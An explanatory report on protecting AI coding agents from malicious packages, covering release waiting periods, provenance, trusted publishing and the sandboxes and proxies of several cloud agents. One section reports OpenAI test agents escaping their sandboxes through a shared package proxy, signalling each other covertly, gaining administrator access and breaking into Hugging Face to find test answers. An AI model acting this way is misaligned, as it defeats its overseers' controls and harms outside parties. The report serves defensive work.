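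YUL defines the latest release as the newest stable version that the registry reports. If an agent had chosen the previous, clean version of axios while 1.14.1 was on npm, YUL would have blocked it and recommended the malicious version. A project that used YUL with a strict waiting period could leave the agent stuck, because YUL would require the newest version while the waiting period blocked it. The two would be compatible if YUL recommended the newest version that had passed the wait, but Sharma and colleagues did not test this. They mention waiting periods only as a cause of delayed updates.

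### Do agents choose versions with known flaws?

An outdated version is not necessarily dangerous, and the YUL study did not count how many of the chosen versions had security flaws. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) collected 117,062 dependency changes from pull requests in popular GitHub projects, some written by agents and some by people. For every package added or updated, they checked whether the chosen version had a security flaw that was already public on the day of the change.

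Agents chose a version with a known flaw in 924 of 37,574 cases (2.46%), and people did so in 659 of 40,110 (1.64%). A fixed version was already available for 86.58% of those choices by agents. The agents' flawed choices were also harder to repair, because the nearest fix required a new major version in 36.8% of cases, compared with 12.9% for people. Moving to a new major version often means changing the project's own code.

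The agents' changes introduced 98 more vulnerable dependencies than they fixed, while people's changes fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. But the two groups may have had different tasks. Someone assigned to clean up old dependencies will fix many vulnerable ones, however they choose versions. Singla and colleagues say they do not know whether the tasks matched, and they treat the human figures only as a background comparison.

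The gap also nearly disappears for the most serious flaws. The agents' choices brought in 290 critical flaws and the people's 305, almost the same rate per dependency. The study appeared in January 2026, so its agents are older than those Sharma and colleagues tested.

These results support keeping packages up to date, but they aren't a reason to install a release on its first day. Sharma and colleagues cite an industry report in which the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version. A three-day wait adds little to that. Also, an old flaw does harm only if someone exploits it, whereas a malicious release can attack every computer that runs it.

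### Exceptions for security fixes

A waiting period does the most harm when a new release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* (Shigeoka, 2025) describes a project whose 24-hour wait blocked an urgent fix until the developers added an exception for the package.

Several tools now waive the waiting period for security fixes automatically. Dependabot proposes these fixes at once, and *package manager trends* reports that Renovate, an update tool, and Hex, a package manager for the language Elixir, can also lift the wait when someone publishes a security advisory. Because the advisory must be about the old version, an attacker cannot skip the wait merely by describing a malicious release as a security fix.

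pnpm's command for repairing known flaws exempts only the lowest version that contains the fix, according to Kochan. This is a narrow exception, since the next release still has to wait. npm leaves the decision to the user. If the wait blocks a fix, npm keeps the vulnerable version, prints a warning and reports a failure. The user can then exempt the package, but by name, so all its future versions skip the wait until someone removes the exception.

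That difference matters because an agent that gets npm's warning could reasonably exempt the package to finish its task. If an attacker took over the package months later, their release would then reach the project immediately.

Exceptions to the waiting period resolve most of the conflict between delaying new releases and installing security fixes quickly, for flaws with a public advisory. They do not help when a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it, or when the advisory comes out days after the fix.

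### What a signed release proves

Trusted publishing replaces long-lived tokens, the kind attackers stole from Nx, Cline and LiteLLM. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and automated job may publish a package. When that job runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity, and npm exchanges the statement for a credential that expires within minutes, so a thief who copies the credential has little time to use it.

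npm also attaches provenance to each package released this way from a public project. Provenance is a signed record of the package's source and build environment, as GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) explains. Users can check that a package came from the expected repository and not from an attacker's laptop.

If a project always publishes with a provenance record, a new version without one can be a useful warning that someone may have bypassed the usual process. The attackers bypassed it at LiteLLM in March, but the project did not yet use trusted publishing, so a missing record was not unusual. An optional rule in pnpm refuses a version if the evidence of how it was published is weaker than for earlier versions.

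A valid provenance record does not show that the code is harmless. In August 2026, attackers used the ChainDrop worm's method to publish ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a code generator. All ten had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The October attack on LiteLLM exposed the same weakness, since the project's own pipeline built and signed the malware. A signature identifies the process that produced a release, so it is still valid when an attacker controls that process.

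A reader could still use the record to find the source code and check it for the malicious change. Few people do this before installing a package, and an agent that treats "signed" as "safe" would skip it.

### The flaw in npm's trusted publishing

Trusted publishing can also let the wrong repository publish a package. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, describes a weakness that Bloom reported to GitHub in June. npm identified the approved repository by its name rather than by the permanent number GitHub gives each one. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could sometimes claim the old name and gain the right to publish the package.

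Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. Its researchers confirmed the problem using their own package and repositories. A release made this way also had valid provenance, which named the repository that had taken over the old name, so someone who checked only the repository's name would have seen the one they expected.

GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. New publishing arrangements now expire after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses them, and the first successful release ties the package to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub has not said whether it also did this for older arrangements that maintainers had already used. Nobody knows whether attackers exploited the flaw.

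Adebayo reports that Bloom stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the packages that were open to takeover, but does not say that anyone had taken it over.

### Human approval before release

npm is adding a step that does not rely on the build process alone. With staged publishing, an automated job uploads a new version, but nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it using a second proof of identity. Since September 2026, maintainers can approve a staged version only after npm has finished scanning it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

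Many projects still publish with tokens that skip two-factor authentication, so that a program can release a version with nobody present. GitHub plans to stop these tokens from publishing directly, starting around January 2027. They will still be able to stage a version for a person to approve.

The change should make stolen tokens much less useful. A thief with a token like those taken from Nx or Cline could upload a malicious version, but it would wait for approval, and the maintainers might notice a release they had not prepared. A worm that republishes every package its victim maintains would need approval for each one. The rule applies only to npm, so it would not have affected LiteLLM.

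According to npm's *trusted publishers*, trusted publishing arrangements created after 3 September 2026 allow only staged publishing by default, but maintainers can also permit direct publishing. Older arrangements keep working as before. If a project allows direct publishing, an attacker who gains control of its release process could still publish without anyone's approval.

Approval also depends on the approver being careful and their computer being secure. The axios attacker controlled the lead maintainer's computer and npm account, and might have been able to approve a staged version. At LiteLLM, the developers had relaxed their approval rule in the week of the October attack because it slowed urgent fixes. npm maintainers who publish often will feel the same pressure to relax approval, although they have far fewer releases to approve than an agent's user has commands.

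## Can a sandbox and a package proxy contain an install?

Containment limits what a package's code can read, change and contact, on the assumption that a bad package will get in and run. It doesn't require anyone to recognise the malware, and it can work whether the code runs during the install or on import.

A sandbox is the restricted environment where the code runs. On a laptop, it may be a set of limits the operating system applies to certain programs. In the cloud, it is usually a container or a virtual machine (VM), which behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel.

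### Files, network and credentials

| Limit | Harm it prevents | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| On reading files | Theft of keys and private documents | LiteLLM's malware searched for saved credentials |
| On changing files | Malware that returns later | Miasma added itself to settings files |
| On network connections | Sending data out, downloading more malware, remote control | The axios install script fetched malware from a server |
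| No credentials present | Misuse of the developer's accounts | Shai-Hulud published infected packages with stolen tokens |

File and network limits depend on each other, as Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code. Without network limits, hostile code can send out any file it can read. Without file limits, the code can alter a program that runs outside the sandbox and reach the network that way.

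Keeping credentials out of the sandbox still helps if both of those limits fail, or if an approved address accepts uploads. The Nx malware uploaded stolen secrets to GitHub, which many coding agents are allowed to contact.

Some tasks need a credential, for example to download from a company's private registry. Both OpenAI and Anthropic suggest keeping it outside the sandbox and having a separate program, often called a broker, add it to approved requests. Code in the sandbox then cannot read the credential but can still use it. If a broker added an npm publishing token to every request to npm, it would be another confused deputy, because a worm that could not copy the token might still publish packages with it. A token that can only download packages avoids this.

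### Installing inside the agent's sandbox

In the simplest design, the agent installs packages in the same sandbox where it runs its other commands. The harness starts the package manager there, and the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to every program it starts, including install scripts. The same limits apply when the tests load the package.

Claude Code has a sandbox for the commands it runs on a developer's own computer. According to Anthropic, the sandbox is off by default and does not run directly on Windows as of 21 October 2026.

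Suppose a developer turns on the sandbox and the agent installs a charting package with a hostile install script. The script can change files only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the developer has added. It can't contact a server until the developer or a setting allows the address. It can still read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials, and it inherits the developer's environment variables. The developer has to list each file and variable that needs protection.

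The sandbox also blocks changes to some files inside the project folder, including the settings for Claude Code and the VS Code editor. This would have prevented some of Miasma's changes, but the protected files do not include package managers' files such as package.json.

Exceptions can undo much of this protection. If an install fails because npm needs to write outside the project folder, for example, Claude Code can retry the command without the sandbox. It normally asks the developer first, but a rule that lets the agent run a command without asking also approves the retry. A developer who has set such a rule for npm installs could therefore run the hostile script with full access and see no prompt. Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox if a component the sandbox needs is missing. Stricter settings turn off both behaviours.

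A project's own settings can loosen the sandbox too, for example by listing commands to run outside it. These commands still go through Claude Code's usual permission checks. An administrator can make the sandbox mandatory so that Claude Code ignores such settings in the repository, which matters most when the repository comes from a stranger.

Codex has stricter defaults on a developer's computer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of 26 May 2026, Codex by default runs commands in a sandbox with no network access, where they can write only to the project folder and temporary folders. The agent therefore needs approval for any install that downloads something. If the project has a Codex settings folder, the sandbox also makes that folder read-only.

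If a developer turns on network access for commands in Codex, those commands can contact any address unless the developer also turns on the separate rules for approved domains. Someone who enables the network to make installs easier could therefore remove the network limit entirely.

### Setup with a network, work without one

Codex's cloud version separates installing packages from the agent's work. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describe the process as of April and May 2026:

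1. Codex creates a container with the project's code and common programming tools.
2. A setup script installs the project's packages, with full internet access and any secrets the user has provided.
3. Codex removes the secrets and, by default, turns off internet access.
4. The agent edits the code and runs the tests offline.
5. The user receives the changes as a diff.

This keeps the secrets from the agent, but not from the packages. Install scripts run during setup, the only stage with both secrets and unrestricted internet access. The charting package's script could send the secrets away before the agent starts.

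Malware that runs only when the package is imported can do much less, because the agent's tests run offline, after Codex has removed the secrets. This design would probably have contained LiteLLM 1.82.7, whose malware ran on import, as long as nothing loaded the package during setup. It would not have contained axios 1.14.1, whose malware ran at install time.

A safer setup script could download the packages without running their code, and run any install scripts only after network access and secrets have been removed. npm 12 makes the download step easier because it skips install scripts by default, as does accepting only wheels in Python. Packages whose install scripts download more files would still fail.

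The user writes the setup script in Codex's settings, not in the repository. For common package managers, however, Codex can install whatever the project's files list. An agent working offline has no permission to install packages, but it can add one to the manifest, and a later setup will install it if a developer accepts the change.

Codex keeps the finished container for up to 12 hours to save time, and on business plans everyone who uses the environment shares the saved copy. If setup installed a malicious release, the copy could spread it to colleagues' tasks even after the registry had removed it. Cline's shared build cache similarly linked jobs that were supposed to be separate.

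### A prebuilt environment

A company can also prevent the agent from installing packages at all. Someone installs the packages in advance from a lockfile, checks them, and saves the result as an image, a complete copy of the disk. Each agent starts from a fresh copy of the image and cannot reach a registry. If it needs another package, it has to propose a change to the manifest and wait for someone to rebuild the image.

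Building the image may require a credential for a private registry, but the agent's session doesn't need that credential. The people who maintain the image control its contents, and an agent can change only its own copy. The packages' code still runs when the agent runs the tests, so the session also needs network limits.

This design makes the agent slower at tasks that need new packages, since it cannot try a library before recommending it. The image also goes out of date, and a bad release inside it reaches every session until someone rebuilds the image.

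As of 29 October 2026, Cursor's cloud agents start from the active Build, a prebuilt disk on which an install script has already run, according to Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup*. But they can run the install command again if a branch changes the dependencies, and they have internet access by default, according to Cursor's undated *Secrets & Network* page. Unless a team restricts that access, the Build saves time but doesn't stop the agent from installing packages.

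Cursor also provides secrets to the agent as environment variables. If the agent has to log in to the app it is testing, Cursor suggests storing the password this way, along with the secret that generates two-factor codes. Any package the agent runs could read these secrets. Install scripts can also request the same identity tokens that the agent uses to access cloud services.

A developer's personal environment takes priority over the team's, so developers can override the team image. Teams have firmer control over the network, because Cursor lets administrators lock that setting for all members (the page describing this is also undated).

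As of 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the cloud version of Claude Code runs a setup script as root in a new VM before Claude starts. Anthropic saves the resulting disk and reuses it for about seven days. Like a lockfile, a disk saved just before the axios attack would have kept the malicious release out of later sessions, unless the agent reinstalled axios. A disk saved during the attack could have kept the release in use for days after npm removed it.

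Unlike Codex, Claude Code applies the same network setting to the setup script and the agent. If the developer chooses no network, the setup script can't install anything from a registry, so the developer can't use these settings alone to download packages first and then run the agent offline.

### What cloud agents can reach by default

| Cloud product | Date of documentation | Agent's network access | Network during setup | Where secrets are available |
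|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | April–May 2026 | None | Unrestricted | Setup only |
| Claude Code | July 2026 | Registries and other approved domains | Same as the agent's | No secrets store, and the GitHub login stays outside the VM |
| GitHub Copilot | June–August 2026 | Registries and other approved domains | Outside the firewall | Setup and the agent's work |
| Cursor | October 2026 (network page undated) | Unrestricted | Enough to install packages | Setup and the agent's work |

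GitHub Copilot's cloud agent has a firewall, which GitHub described on 25 August 2026. By default, it allows access to common package registries, so the agent can install packages. The firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its command line, not the setup steps. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it and that it "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution".

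According to GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*, as of 25 June 2026, programs in both the setup steps and the agent's session can read the secrets assigned to the agent. GitHub hides the values in its logs, but a package can still read them. GitHub withholds the secrets that belong to the project's other automated jobs, which may include publishing tokens. The setup steps also have their own GitHub token, and in November GitHub advised companies to give it as few permissions as possible.

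Cursor's agents run commands without asking for approval, according to the company's undated *Security overview*. To limit the damage from a hostile instruction, Cursor relies on network restrictions and on removing certain secrets from transcripts, command output and code changes. The network is open by default, though, so a team has to turn on the restrictions itself.

A list of approved domains that includes package registries often allows much more than an install needs. Claude Code's default list also includes general cloud services from Amazon and Google, where anyone can rent storage. A package could send stolen files there, although Anthropic filters the traffic. Codex users who turn on internet access can choose a similar list of common domains and block ordinary uploads to them.

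GitHub is harder to leave off the list, because agents need it to fetch and submit code. Claude Code's cloud version sends GitHub requests through a separate proxy, which holds the real login and allows programming requests only to the session's repositories. This would probably have blocked uploads like those in the Nx attack. GitHub says Copilot's token is limited by default to the repository the agent is working in.

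Docker's sandbox for coding agents starts with the strictest network setting, which blocks all outgoing connections unless a rule allows them, according to Docker's undated page *Default security posture*. The user therefore has to approve a registry before the agent can install anything from it.

### A package proxy as the only way out

A package proxy is a server that fetches packages from public registries for machines with no other internet access. When the agent asks for the charting package, the package manager gets it through the proxy. The install script still runs in the sandbox, but it can contact only the proxy. Malware like that in axios could not download its next stage from the attacker's server or receive commands.

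The proxy can hold the login for a private registry, so the sandbox doesn't need it. It can also apply a waiting period or a package firewall's checks to every install. Network administrators control the proxy, and neither the agent nor a repository should be able to change its rules.

A company that uses Copilot can build something close to this. Since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), administrators have been able to approve an internal registry for all their repositories, turn off the recommended list and stop repositories from adding addresses. The agent could then reach only the internal registry and the GitHub addresses the firewall always allows. The firewall doesn't cover setup steps, so those would still need separate restrictions.

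The proxy has the internet access that the sandbox lacks. If code in the sandbox can make the proxy contact other addresses, the network limit fails.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests, run that year, of how well the company's models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install packages through Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog and run internally by OpenAI.

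According to its technical report, OpenAI used the proxy to allow necessary installs while reducing direct contact with the outside world. Many sandboxes shared one login for the proxy, and that login also let them store files. In May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving notes for each other there, which they could do without exploiting a flaw.

From 26 May, agents also used flaws in the service to reach the internet. By 26 June, some had administrator access to it. After the service failed on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new sandboxes and blocked the parts it knew to be vulnerable.

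The tests resumed on 7 July. A day later, agents were leaving messages in the proxy again and had regained internet access through it. They used previously unknown flaws and login details they found online to break into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find solutions to their tests. OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July.

The attackers in this case were the agents themselves, but a hostile package in one of those sandboxes could have contacted the same proxy, and the package's author might have known about the same flaws. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that Codex's normal harness and instructions cut such break-ins to less than 1% of the original rate. Those protections influence the model, so they would not stop hostile code already in a package.

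Sharing the proxy allowed agents in separate tests to combine their discoveries. Sharing would also create a risk with hostile packages, because an attacker who gained control of the proxy might be able to change what it sends to every sandbox. Giving each sandbox its own login makes requests easier to trace, but only separate proxies remove the shared point of failure.

Agents could also write to the proxy, although installing packages only requires reading from it. Removing the shared login didn't fully solve this, because the rebuilt service still let agents create folders without logging in. A proxy for installs should reject every write request, whoever sends it.

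The most serious weakness was the proxy's unrestricted internet access. The proxy needed to go online to fetch packages, but flaws in the service let agents use its connection to contact other sites. A separate firewall that limited the proxy to the necessary registries would have blocked those sites even with the flaws.

OpenAI has since added controls of this kind. It limits outgoing connections to approved destinations, and uses network gateways and independent firewalls that sandboxes should not be able to alter. Its high-risk sandboxes may not reach the internet, even through another service, except for a tightly controlled one that provides cached web content. They must also run in VMs with two separate layers of network limits. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services these sandboxes can contact, on the assumption that any one part may fail.

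Fast patching could help only after someone noticed the flaws. OpenAI blocked the first known ones within about two days of the outage, but by then agents had been reaching the internet through the proxy for nearly six weeks. A team at OpenAI had seen some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to one of the tests and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI now plans regular automated searches for flaws and is building tools to shut down a test quickly.

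OpenAI's agents were unusually capable and persistent, and most package malware is much simpler. A proxy would still stop malware that is built only to contact its own server. Defenders facing a more capable attacker have to plan for the possibility that the attacker may take over the proxy itself.

### A bad package in the finished software

Even perfect containment protects only the machine where the agent works. Suppose the agent installs the malicious charting package in a sandbox with no secrets and no network. Its malware finds nothing to steal, the tests pass, and the agent submits changes that list the package in the manifest and lockfile. A developer accepts the changes, and the company's build server, which holds publishing credentials, installs the same package. If the package is part of a website, its code may also run in customers' browsers.

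The sandbox can make the malware harder to notice, because a failed connection may leave no visible sign. Copilot handles this well: when its firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer who sees that installing a charting package tried to connect to an unknown server has good reason to investigate.

GitHub also checks new dependencies in agents' changes against its database of known security problems. In June 2026 it extended this check to other companies' agents on its platform, including Claude and Codex, according to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026). The same service scans the agent's code for flaws and exposed secrets.

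The dependency check misses package takeovers that nobody has reported yet, so it is worth repeating just before the developer accepts the changes and again before the build server installs anything.

The package may also have changed the agent's settings in the project folder, as Miasma did. As of July 2026, Claude Code runs commands from a repository's settings both in the cloud and on developers' computers, so a command added in the cloud could later run on a laptop. GitHub recommends requiring a designated team's approval for any edit to an agent's configuration files.
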